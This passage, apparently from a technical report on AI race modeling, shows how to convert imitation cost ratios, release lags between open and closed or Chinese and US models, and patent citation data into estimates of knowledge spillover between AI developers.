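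The conversion can allow for this. Let u be what the follower would have spent alone, divided by what the leader spent. If spending leaks, the follower's cost is then u(1 − β) times the leader's, and

β = 1 − k/u

If results leak under the square rule, β = 1 − √(k/u). The basic formulas are the special case in which u is 1. Suppose a copy costs 10% more than the original, so k is 1.1, and the follower working alone would have spent 50% more than the leader, so u is 1.5. With spending leakage, β is 1 − 1.1/1.5, or about 0.27. Comparing the follower's spending only with that of the more skilled leader hides this saving.

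Nobody observes u, but a high ratio puts a lower limit on it. If leakage can't hurt the follower, u must be at least as large as k, so without leakage a follower with a k of 1.1 would have paid at least 10% more than the leader. This limit tells us something useful about the follower's ability, but β could still be anything from zero upwards.

The cost of absorbing a leak can also raise the ratio. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, model this cost and find that costly absorption makes a firm's own research more effective and lowers the effective spillover. In the simplest case, where u is 1 and absorbing the leak costs a share s of the leader's spending, k = 1 − β + s. A follower with a β of 0.35 and an s of 0.30 has a k of 0.95 and appears to have learned almost nothing. A race model should use 0.05 if it has no absorption cost, and 0.35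 only if it includes that cost separately.

However, absorption can't easily push k above 1. If using the leak would cost a follower more than the leak was worth, the follower could ignore it and do the work itself. Ratios above 1 need some other explanation, such as lower skill, a mistake or a legal obstacle.

Mansfield's definition of imitation cost includes the cost of inventing around patents, so the analyst should take this cost out when modeling a race where developers don't enforce patents against each other. For the patented products, the median estimate was that the patent raised imitation cost by 11%. In prescription drugs the median was about 30%, and in Mansfield's figures for 33 products, patents at least doubled the cost of imitation for six. A product with a k of 0.65 and a patent that raised imitation cost by 11% would have had a k of 0.59 without the patent, and β would be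 0.41 instead of 0.35.

Ratios above 1 give negative values of β. The analyst should keep these values while averaging and apply the lower limit of zero only to the result. Dropping the ratios or setting their β to zero would bias the average upward. Suppose a product's true ratio is 1, but measurement error gives two estimates of 0.8 and 1.2. The values of β are then 0.2 and −0.2, which correctly average to zero. Replacing the negative value with zero would raise the average to 0.1.

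### What belongs in each cost

The formulas work only if both costs cover the same activities and lead to the same result. Cost figures for AI development often fail to meet one of these conditions.

In principle, counting the leader's failed attempts makes the largest difference to k. Suppose a leader spends 60 units on ideas that don't work and 40 on the one that does, and a follower that has heard which idea works spends 40. If the leader's costs include the failures, k is 0.4 and β is 0.6. If they don't, k is 1 and β is 0, even though the follower saved 60 units by avoiding the failed ideas.

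The cost of imitation also includes the follower's failed attempts and those of followers that gave up. If two equally capable firms each spend 65 units trying to match a result that cost the leader 100, and only one succeeds, the successful firm's k is 0.65 but the cost per successful copy is 1.3 times the leader's. A sample of completed copies is also biased toward low costs, since Mansfield found that rivals were more likely to enter within four years when imitation was cheap. Including the 14 products that nobody had copied reduces this bias but requires relying on the innovators' estimates.

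Both costs should include staff, but salaries differ between countries. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, earn $100,000 to $200,000. If a follower employed the same number of people for the same time at half the salary, its staff cost ratio would be 0.5 even with no leakage. Counting researcher-years instead of salaries avoids this problem. Alternatively, the pay difference can be included in u.

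Total company spending is a poor substitute for research cost because it includes the computing that serves customers. According to Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, which relies on press reports for Anthropic, that company spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on running models for users. MiniMax spent $142 million and $38 million on the same items in the first nine months of the year. Its staff cost another $48 million, about a third as much as its research computing, so a ratio based on computing alone would omit a sizeable cost.

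A developer that buys a cluster and trains ten models on it shouldn't charge the full purchase price to the first model. The simplest method is to charge both the innovator and the imitator the rental price for the hours they used. Published accounts may not include enough information to do this. Z.ai's disclosed figure, for example, covers the computing services it bought from others but leaves out hardware it owned.

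The ratio also gives k only if the follower matched the leader's performance. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from limited public information. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, RoseTTAFold's training computation was about 0.47 times AlphaFold 2's, which would make β 0.53. But RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Closing that gap would have taken more computation, possibly a lot more, so 0.47 is too low for k. The ratio also omits both teams' experiments.

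### DeepSeek-V3 and the cost of the final run

The most quoted cost in AI imitation is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for the full training of its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes.

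The $5.576 million does not cover DeepSeek's previous model, V2, or the development of another DeepSeek model, R1, but V3 drew on both. V3 uses two designs that DeepSeek had already tested in V2, and its last training stage, which took only 5,000 of the chip-hours, used reasoning examples from R1.

Dividing this figure by a leader's full research bill gives a meaningless result. With OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024 as the denominator, k would be 0.001 and β would be 0.999. It is better to compare one final run with another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on more capable H100 chips and performed about as well or worse. The ratio of V3's GPU-hours to Llama's is 0.09, which gives a β of 0.91.

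V3 needed less computing partly because of DeepSeek's own methods, including a new way of balancing work across the parts of the model and training with lower-precision numbers. DeepSeek would have had those savings without Meta, so they belong in u, and the full 91% can't be counted as work leaked from Meta. If those methods alone accounted for the fall to 0.09 of Meta's cost, β would be zero.

Final training runs are also a small share of research computing spending. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the computing behind V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million, excluding staff costs. DeepSeek has not published its share, so this range is only illustrative.

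When both sides report only their final runs, the analyst can convert to a ratio of total research computing with

k for all research computing = k for final runs × (leader's share ÷ follower's share)

where each share is the final run's part of the total. Take a final-run ratio of 0.65 and give the leader OpenAI's share. If the follower has Z.ai's share, the full ratio is 0.51 and β is 0.49. If it has MiniMax's, the full ratio is 0.28 and β is 0.72. The final run alone would have given 0.35.

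The direction of this adjustment makes sense because a follower that already knows what works can skip experiments and put more of its computing into the final run. Denain and Wu see MiniMax's higher share as consistent with that, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and they regard three companies with wide error margins as weak evidence either way. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model. Without that model, the company's share falls to about 12%, which removes most of the difference from OpenAI.

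A race model with a separate term for each side's computing already counts the final training run, so the analyst should subtract the run from both costs, as with Mansfield's factories. If the run costs each side 10 units in the running example, the remaining costs are 55 units for the follower and 90 for the leader, which raises β from 0.35 to 0.39.

### Costs that fall while the follower waits

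A follower that starts later may pay less simply because prices have dropped. If the cost of the work halves every H months and the follower does it L months after the leader, the ratio at constant prices is

k × 2^(L/H)

In the running example, L is seven months. If costs halve yearly, the multiplier is 1.5, and k rises from 0.65 to about 0.97. With spending leakage, β drops from 0.35 to 0.03, so almost all of the imitator's saving came from waiting.

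The rate of decline therefore matters as much as the measured ratio, and the analyst has to choose a suitable rate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. These are the prices users pay to run models, and they don't measure the cost of discovering how to build one. Using their rate of decline here could reduce the estimated leakage to zero even if leakage occurred.

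Also, only some costs fall over time. Suppose the leader spent 60 of its 100 units on computing, which halves in price each year, and 40 on staff, whose pay stays the same. Seven months later, the same work costs 80 units, so k becomes 0.81 and β is 0.19.

Whether this correction is right also depends on why the cost fell. If chips became cheaper, the follower would have benefited without the leader, so the correction is right. If the work became cheaper because the leader published a more efficient training method, the lower cost is itself leakage, and correcting for it removes what the analyst is trying to measure. Counting computation instead of dollars accounts for chip prices but does not solve the second problem.

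L should measure the time between when the leader and the follower did the work, which can differ from the time between their results. If the leader worked steadily for ten months and the follower for seven, and their results came seven months apart, the midpoints of their work are 8.5 months apart. Setting L to 8.5 months raises the corrected ratio to 1.06 and makes β negative.

Falling prices lower u, the follower's cost of working alone, while inexperience raises it. Suppose a follower would have had to spend 30% more than the leader at the same prices, and all costs halve every year. After seven months, u is 1.3 × 0.67, or 0.87, so a k of 0.65 gives a β of 0.25. Correcting only for inexperience would have given a β of 0.50, and correcting only for prices would have given 0.03.

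## Turning an imitation lag into a catch-up rate

Measuring a lag takes only two dates, so analysts have many more lags than cost ratios for AI. To convert a lag into a catch-up rate, an analyst has to assume how fast the follower would have progressed on its own and know how the people who measured the lag decided that one model matched another.

### A follower that keeps its distance

In the simplified version of Gan's model, the gap G settles at (g − h)/φ, where leakage exactly makes up the difference between the leader's speed g and the follower's independent progress h. The leader needs a time of G/g to cover that distance, which is the lag, so

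L = (1 − h/g)/φ

and the catch-up rate is

φ = (1 − h/g)/L

A lag of seven months is 0.58 of a year. If the follower would make no progress on its own, φ is 1.71 per year. If it would move at half the leader's speed, φ is 0.86, and at four-fifths of the leader's speed, φ is 0.34. The rate can exceed 1 because leakage continuously closes the gap in proportion to its remaining size. At 1.71 per year, leakage would close 82% of a gap in a year if nothing else changed it.

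A short lag alone is not evidence of high leakage. A developer that is two months behind and would run at 95% of the leader's speed without leakage has a φ of 0.3 per year. A developer that is 12 months behind and does no useful research has a higher φ, 1 per year, despite its longer lag.

The formula can also convert claims about how much of a follower's progress is copied into a value of φ. Once the gap stops changing, the follower moves at the leader's speed, so leakage supplies a share 1 − h/g of its progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report on Chinese AI models, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. If "much" means half, a seven-month lag gives a φ of 0.86 per year, and if it means 80%, φ is 1.37. Extraction is only one channel of leakage, so the total share could be higher. A second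 measurement, such as the catch-up time that Gan used, can separate h from φ without relying on such claims.

The choice of capability scale matters too, because the formula assumes that the leader climbs steadily on it. Suppose a model measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, in hours of human work. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts the doubling time of this length at about four months for software engineering. A leader seven months ahead can then handle tasks 3.4 times as long as the follower can. If g and h are now growth rates and leakage closes a share of the gap in hours, the formula becomes

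φ = (g − h)/(e^(gL) − 1)

When h is zero, φ is 0.88 per year, about half the 1.71 that the same lag gives on a scale where each doubling counts as one step. Measured in hours, the gap is large compared with what the follower can do, so the follower can keep pace by closing a small share of it each month. Taking φ from one scale and using it on the other will give the wrong lag.

### When the lag is still changing

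The gap moves halfway to its long-run value in 0.69/φ years, which is about five months if φ is 1.71 per year and two years if φ is 0.34. When leakage is low, the lag may therefore still mostly reflect how late the follower started, so the formula is least reliable for a capable follower that copies little.

If the lag is growing or shrinking, the analyst can replace the 1 in the formula with the follower's actual speed relative to the leader's:

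φ = (follower's speed/g − h/g)/L

For example, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to data on task length from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. On these figures, open models are moving 1.41 times as fast as closed ones. If open models would move at half the leader's speed on their own, φ is 2.5 per year, whereas the steady formula gives 1.4.

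However, if those trends continued, open models would catch up within 11 months, and other measurements differ on whether the gap is narrowing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found the gap narrowing. Open models trailed by six to 10 months on its hacking tests through most of 2025 and by four to seven in mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the gap in general capability widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. Because the evidence is mixed, a steady lag seems a reasonable starting assumption, but the Mozilla figures show that assuming one could make φ wrong by almost a factor of two.

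### From a lag to a chance per period

Some race models need the chance that a rival draws level in each month or year. The simplest conversion assumes that a rival which hasn't yet matched a result has the same chance of doing so every month. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of a match within a time T is

1 − e^(−T/M)

where M is the mean wait. With a mean of seven months, the chance is 13% within a month, 35% within three months and 82% within a year.

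If seven months is the median instead, half of all waits are shorter than that and the chance within a year is

1 − 2^(−12/7)

or 70%. The mean in this case is about 10 months, because a few very long waits pull it up. A source that gives a "typical" lag may mean either, and the difference matters more in shorter periods. The monthly chance is 13% in one case and 9% in the other.

Chances also aren't proportional to time. An analyst who divides 82% by 12 gets a monthly chance of 6.8%, which compounds to only 57% over a year. Multiplying the monthly rate of one in seven by 12 gives 171%, which can't be a probability. Finding the rate first and then applying the formula to the model's period avoids both errors. The same formula converts φ into the share of a fixed gap that closes in one period.

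The resulting rate covers every way the rival can catch up, including its own research. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the total rate is x + m, where x comes from the rival's research and m from imitation. A mean wait of seven months gives a total rate of 1/7, or about 0.143, a month. If the rival would have needed 20 months on average without imitation, x is 1/20, or 0.05, and m is about 0.093.

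With a mean lag of seven months, an exponential distribution allows a rival to match a result the day after it appears, whereas a fixed delay has every rival arriving after exactly seven months. The difference matters for a leader that wants six months to test a model before anyone else has one like it. The fixed delay guarantees those six months, but exponential waits give a 58% chance that a rival arrives sooner. After a year, a match is certain under the fixed delay, while exponential waits leave an 18% chance that the leader is still alone.

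A fixed delay also differs from a catch-up rate. If the leader halts, a follower with a fixed seven-month delay catches up seven months later. Another follower might have the same lag but close a constant share of the remaining gap each month, in addition to advancing through its own work at half the leader's earlier speed. That follower would take 9.7 months to catch up.

Real waits probably fall between the extremes, since even a well-informed rival has to train a model. Raschka lists lags at release for several leading open-weight models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The average is 107 days and none is below 60, whereas an exponential distribution with that mean would put 43% of waits below 60 days. Five prominent models are a small and selective sample, but they suggest a minimum delay. A modeller could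 assume that nobody matches a result for three months and that the monthly chance of a match is constant afterwards. If the mean is still seven months, the chance of a match is zero within the first three months, 53% by six months and 89% by a year.

### Results that nobody has copied yet

Averages of completed copies leave out the results that rivals found hardest to match. Suppose a study follows ten results for 24 months, and rivals copy six of them after an average of eight months. That average ignores the evidence from the other four, which rivals did not copy in the full 24 months.

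If the chance of a copy is constant, the right estimate divides the total time that results spent waiting by the number of copies. The six copied results waited 6 × 8 = 48 months between them, and the other four waited 4 × 24 = 96. That makes 144 months of waiting for six copies, so the estimated mean wait is 24 months. (It equals the length of the study only by coincidence.) The formula comes from the probability of the data. If r is the monthly rate of copying, that probability is proportional to

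r⁶ × e^(−144r)

which is highest when r is 6/144, or one in 24.

The correction triples the mean wait and cuts the chance of a copy within a year from 78% to 39%. Entering the four uncopied results as though rivals had matched them at 24 months gives a mean of 14.4 months, which is still too short because the real waits are longer than 24 months.

Even the corrected figure is rough. With only six copies, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 65 months. It also depends on all ten results being equally easy for rivals to copy. If the four uncopied ones rely on a secret that nobody else will find, the model should have a 40% chance that a result never leaks and a mean wait of about eight months for the rest. A longer study could help tell these cases apart. If the mean wait is 24 months, rivals should copy two or three of the remaining four in the next two years.

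AI has had several such results. When Epoch AI compared Chinese and US models in late 2025, no Chinese model had outscored OpenAI's o3, released that April. A list of completed matches from that time would omit o3. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in late January 2026, is about one point ahead of o3. The wait was therefore at most about nine months, longer than the seven-month average for the period.

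Epoch's daily method handles this problem better than a list of completed matches would. While a result remains unmatched, the measured lag grows by a day every day, so the average includes the wait so far. The longest lag in the series, 14 months, built up this way before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. But the method can't count any waiting after the data end.

Some capabilities have no measurable lag yet because the trailing models haven't matched the leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most severe outcome, running code of their choice on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Similarly,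 UK AISI cautions that its lag estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. An analyst should record such capabilities as not yet matched, along with the time elapsed so far.

### Learning of a result and matching it

A rival usually has to learn about a result before it can copy it. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) measured how long this learning takes, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information about how the new product or process worked within about a year.

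Neither figure is an imitation lag. A rival may know how a product works without having one to sell, and the time to learn of a development decision is counted from when the leader begins work, possibly years before it has a result. Suppose a leader takes 36 months from decision to result, and a rival learns of the project after 15 months and then needs 28 months to develop its own version. The rival finishes in month 43, so the imitation lag is seven months.

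The distinction helps answer questions about secrecy. If the leader hides its project for six more months and nothing else changes, the rival finishes in month 49 and the lag grows from seven months to 13. For a follower that would move at half the leader's speed on its own, φ falls from 0.86 to 0.46 per year. A single measured lag combines the time to learn with the time to build, so we can't tell from it how much of the lag secrecy could change.

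The public often learns of an AI result when a developer releases a model, which the developer may have had for months. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on a Chinese model, US companies tend to take months to release their models, and Chinese developers use that time to keep improving their benchmark scores. Interconnects considers this probably the largest reason that Chinese developers stay near the frontier. If so, their measured lag is short partly because of release schedules rather than leakage.

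Suppose the leader holds each model for three months before release, the follower releases immediately, and their public models are seven months apart. The true lag is then 10 months. The effect on φ depends on how leakage works. Former employees can carry over knowledge of unreleased models, so leakage through them acts on the whole 10-month gap. With h at half the leader's speed, this gives a φ of 0.6 per year. If the follower learns only by studying released products, leakage acts on the seven-month public gap, so φ stays at 0.86 per year and the race model needs a separate three-month delay before leakage begins. Both versions put the follower 10 months behind.

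### Current lags between AI models

The newest figures come from Raschka's comparison of December 3, 2026, which uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to score models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured how long before the release of its weights a proprietary model scoring at least as high had first become publicly available. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed while Kimi's score stayed the same. The best proprietary model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

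The lag between open and closed models therefore has a sawtooth pattern. It drops when a better open model appears and rises by a day each day until the next one. If the next leading open model came 100 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would climb from 64 days to 164 and average 114. The smooth equation for φ describes the gap at every moment, so the lag averaged over all days suits it better than the lag at release.

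Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models is a daily average of this kind, covering January 1 to May 28, 2026. Its seven-month lag for Chinese models is also a daily average, but one that treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Raschka's 93 days is also the newest estimate of the lag between China and the United States, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese and the proprietary model it matched is American. That lag was measured on a single day and on a different index, so it doesn't show that the Chinese lag has halved since 2025.

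Raschka and Epoch also treat ties differently. For example, a leader might reach a score of 150 in January and stay there until it jumps to 155 in June, and a follower might reach 150 in July. Raschka's rule measures the lag from the first day the leader had that score, which gives six months, while Epoch's measures it from the last day the leader's score was no higher than 150, which gives one month.

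Both methods measure backwards from the follower's current model. A race model that needs a chance of matching requires a measurement forwards, from a leader's result to the first rival that equals it, and the two can differ widely. In Raschka's comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has a lag of 71 days, counted from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Llama didn't necessarily equal GPT-4o, since the rule requires only that the proprietary model score at least as high. On a composite of four benchmarks used by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o about 95. SemiAnalysis found that open models matched GPT-4o only with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

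The choice of benchmark can change the measured lag as much as the choice of method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas, including two that developers could not have trained on. It combined the results using a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as capable as models two months old. With h at half the leader's speed, φ is 0.75 per year on CAISI's benchmarks and 3.0 per year on those DeepSeek reported.

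Several groups assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, so it is a good test of how much the estimated lag depends on the measurement. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 3.4 months behind on another Artificial Analysis index. CAISI (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. UK AISI also found a four-month lag on 70 narrow hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months old. UK AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and says its setup may slightly underestimate open models.

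Estimates of the lag for the same model therefore range from 3.4 to seven months, so φ varies twofold even though who leaked what hasn't changed. Long tasks may be harder to copy than short ones, which would be a real difference in leakage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months on its general index.

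Whether a result counts as copied can depend on the threshold for a match. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of 10 attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3 had therefore matched the leaders by July 2026 if one success is enough, but not if a match requires equal reliability.

The table converts some of these lags with the steady formula.

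| Comparison | Lag | φ per year if h = 0 | φ per year if h is half of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks DeepSeek reported (CAISI) | 2 months | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Open and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| The same, requiring a higher score (Epoch AI) | 6 months | 2.0 | 1.0 |
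| Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's benchmarks (CAISI) | 8 months | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Varying the lag from two to 10 months changes φ by a factor of five. Varying h from zero to four-fifths of the leader's speed changes it by another factor of five, so φ could be anywhere from 0.24 to 6.0 per year. As with cost ratios, an analyst who is unsure which lag is right should convert each lag to a value of φ before averaging.

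The right lag to use depends on the question. For a model of when dangerous capabilities become available to anyone who can download them, the analyst should use the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open model that matches it on tests of those capabilities. For a race between developers, the lag between their best internal models matters more. Private benchmarks are better for estimating that lag, because followers may have tuned their models to the public ones. The analyst should also add an allowance for the time that leaders hold models back. For example, if we take CAISI's estimate of eight months and assume that the leader tests its models for three months longer than the follower does, the lag is 11 months. If leakage acts on that whole gap and the follower would move at half the leader's speed without leakage, φ is 0.55 per year, less than a third of the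 2.0 that Raschka's 93 days would give.

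## What citation rates can and cannot set

Simple algebra can turn cost ratios and lags into a leakage parameter once the analyst has supplied the missing inputs, but it can't do the same for citations. If 30 of the 100 references in a follower's technical report point to the leader's papers, the leader could have contributed almost none of the follower's capability or almost all of it. Researchers cite papers to credit an idea, compare results or place their work in a field, and the reference looks the same whether the cited paper saved a year of experiments or an afternoon. The count also depends on publishing habits. A developer that describes the same research in two papers instead of one may double its citations to the leader without having learned anything more.

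*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of QK-norm, a technique that helps keep training stable. The release report for the language model Qwen3 credits it to a 2023 paper, and in public reference code it takes two added lines and two changed ones compared with Meta's Llama. The citation shows where the technique came from, but measuring what it contributed requires training the model with and without it. Such tests are scarce even for the parts that developers present as new. In 40 release reports, Türkoğlu found a controlled comparison for only 19 of 73 claims of novelty.

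### How citations rise and fall

Economists have used the dates of citations to estimate how fast knowledge spreads. In *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, Caballero and Jaffe (1993) took a random 1% sample of patents granted in the United States between 1975 and autumn 1992. The 12,592 patents in the sample contained almost 82,000 citations to earlier patents.

Two processes shape the pattern. Inventors need time to find out about an idea, and newer ideas gradually make it obsolete. If inventors who haven't seen the idea come across it at a constant rate d, a share 1 − e^(−dt) of them have seen it after t years. If its usefulness decays at a rate z, a share e^(−zt) of that usefulness is left. The rate at which new patents use an idea of age t is then

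p(1 − e^(−dt))e^(−zt)

where p is the idea's potency, meaning how much later work it feeds into. (The paper's letters are γ for d, β for z and δ for p, so its β is a rate of obsolescence and not a spillover coefficient.)

The curve peaks when the gain from more inventors learning of the idea just offsets the loss from obsolescence. Setting its slope to zero gives

de^(−dt) = z(1 − e^(−dt))

and solving for t gives the age at the peak:

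ln(1 + d/z) / d

In the simplest version Caballero and Jaffe estimated, d is 0.82 a year and z is 0.074. The average inventor then learns of an idea after 1/d years, or about 15 months, and citations peak at about three years. Three years is also the most common lag in the raw data, although the mean is about 16 years because some patents receive citations for decades.

Different values of d and z can produce a citation peak at the same age, so an analyst can't infer them from the peak alone. If d and z were both 0.23, citations would also peak at three years, but the average inventor would take more than four years to learn of the idea. At age 20, however, the citation rate would be 31% of its peak in the first case and 4% in the second. Estimating d therefore requires many years of citations, which papers about recent AI models don't yet have.

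When Caballero and Jaffe made obsolescence depend on the number of patents granted since an idea appeared, instead of on elapsed time, the sum of squared errors fell by about 30% and d fell to about 0.7. Obsolescence averaged 6% to 7% a year over the century but reached 10% to 12% by 1990, as patents multiplied. If AI works the same way, a field-wide pause would slow obsolescence as well as discovery, and the leader's last papers would stay useful to followers for longer.

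They consider their result broadly consistent with Mansfield's survey of how quickly technology leaks out, in which rivals understood 70% of product innovations within 12 months and only 17% took them more than 18 months. Both figures fit a d of about 1.2 a year. With a d of 0.7, rivals would understand only half of the innovations within 12 months. Part of the difference may arise because the citation lag runs until the patent office grants the later patent, which can be years after its inventor used the idea.

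The diffusion rate d has the same units as the catch-up rate φ, but it describes only how quickly people learn of an idea. If the leader publishes only minor results, every rival could read them within a week and the gap would hardly change.

### What the height of the curve leaves open

The shape of the curve gives d and z, but its height gives only the product of p and c, where c is the number of citations recorded for each idea that inventors use. Doubling c and halving p would therefore produce the same citations.

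Both quantities may change over time. The average patent made 5.0 citations in 1975 and 7.6 in 1992. Caballero and Jaffe attribute the rise mostly to changes in citation practice, including computer searches that made earlier patents easier to find. They set c to 1 for 1975, fixed the potency of one group of patents, and estimated the other years relative to those. In the most flexible version, c doubled by 1992, and potency fell to about a fifth of its initial level over the century. An analyst who ignored the change in citation practice would have concluded from the extra citations that spillovers were growing.

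The economist Ariel Pakes, in a comment published with the paper, worried that the fall in potency was an artefact of the model's assumption that usefulness declines exponentially. If very old patents keep attracting more citations than this assumption predicts, the model will estimate them to be unusually potent, and today's patents might look just as potent after another 50 years. Caballero and Jaffe reported that allowing for a longer tail improved the fit but left most of the fall in potency. Zvi Griliches, another economist, pointed out that an idea can lose its citations without becoming obsolete. Economists seldom cite Douglas, for example, though they still use the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for output.

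Caballero and Jaffe had to use data on US economic growth to find the level of potency rather than its changes. Their estimate, 0.199, is the value that makes their model of the whole economy grow at the postwar American rate when the labour force is set to 1. Setting the labour force to 2 would halve the estimate, so it cannot be used directly as β in a race model.

### Asking inventors and counting examiners

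The curve also assumes that a citation means someone used the earlier idea. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty, in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, checked this by writing to inventors. They asked each one about three earlier patents, presenting all three as cited in the inventor's own 1993 patent. The patent had cited only two, and the third was a placebo from the same year and technical class. They received 166 full or partial responses from these inventors and another 214 from inventors whose patents had been cited.

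Inventors reported high familiarity with the earlier invention in 28% of answers about real citations, and little familiarity in just under half. For the placebos, over 80% of answers were the lowest possible rating. In about 38% of answers, inventors said they had learned of the cited invention before or while working on the new one. In around a third, they said they learned of it only after the work was essentially complete, often while preparing the patent application. In nearly a third, they first heard of it from the survey.

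Taking all the survey questions together, Jaffe and colleagues judged that about a quarter of citations reflected a fairly clear spillover, half reflected none, and the rest were uncertain. The survey mostly asked whether knowledge had passed between inventors, not how much work it saved, so multiplying a citation count by 0.25 does not give an estimate of leakage.

Many of the unfamiliar citations come from patent examiners, the officials who check whether an invention is new. In 2001 the US patent office began marking the citations its examiners added. Alcácer and Gittelman (2004), in *How do I know what you know?*, used these marks to count citations in all 442,839 patents granted from January 2001 to August 2003. Examiners had added 40% of the 5.4 million citations, but 67% of those on the average patent. The two figures differ because some inventors supplied very long lists. For example,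 if one patent has 18 citations from its inventor and two from an examiner, and another has five, all from an examiner, then examiners added 28% of all the citations but an average of 55% per patent. About 40% of patents had no citations from the inventor's side.

Random extra citations would add noise but not bias. To test whether examiners' choices were random, Alcácer and Gittelman compared about 16,000 citations from 1,500 of the patents. Examiners and inventors cited almost the same pattern of places, but examiners chose patents closer in age and technical field than inventors did. Alcácer and Gittelman had expected inventors to cite the closer work. The published version, *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (2006), warns that pooling inventor and examiner citations can bias conclusions about what inventors knew or make those conclusions look more certain than they are.

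If examiners also preferred recent patents in the 1970s and 1980s, citations peaked earlier than inventors' learning did, which biases the estimate of d upward. The delay in granting patents has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured the two errors together, so we can't assume that they cancel.

### Comparing one flow with another

Jaffe and colleagues call the evidence a "half-full cup" and argue that aggregate citations can still indicate how strongly knowledge flows between organisations or countries. If a quarter of all citations reflect real learning, and a follower cites one rival 400 times and another 200 times, the expected numbers of real flows are 100 and 50. The ratio is still two to one, even though most of the citations reflect no learning. Chance matters less as the counts grow. With 400 citations, the number of real flows would typically be within about nine of 100.

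The argument fails if the share of empty citations differs between rivals. Suppose everyone cites the first rival's famous papers out of courtesy, so that only 15% of the follower's 400 citations to that rival reflect real learning, compared with 40% of its 200 citations to the second. The real flows are then 60 and 80, and the follower learned more from the rival it cited half as often. A larger sample doesn't correct this.

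Comparisons also have to allow for size, since a country with more patents offers more to cite. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, use a measure that compares two shares:

(share of A's outside citations that go to B) ÷ (B's share of all patents outside A)

A value above 1 means A cites B more often than it would if it picked outside patents at random. If 30% of A's outside citations go to B and B holds 20% of outside patents, the value is 1.5.

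This adjusted measure is closer to β than a raw count is. A race model already multiplies β by the amount of research the rival does, so an analyst who set β from raw counts would count the rival's size twice. The difference could be large, because China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197.

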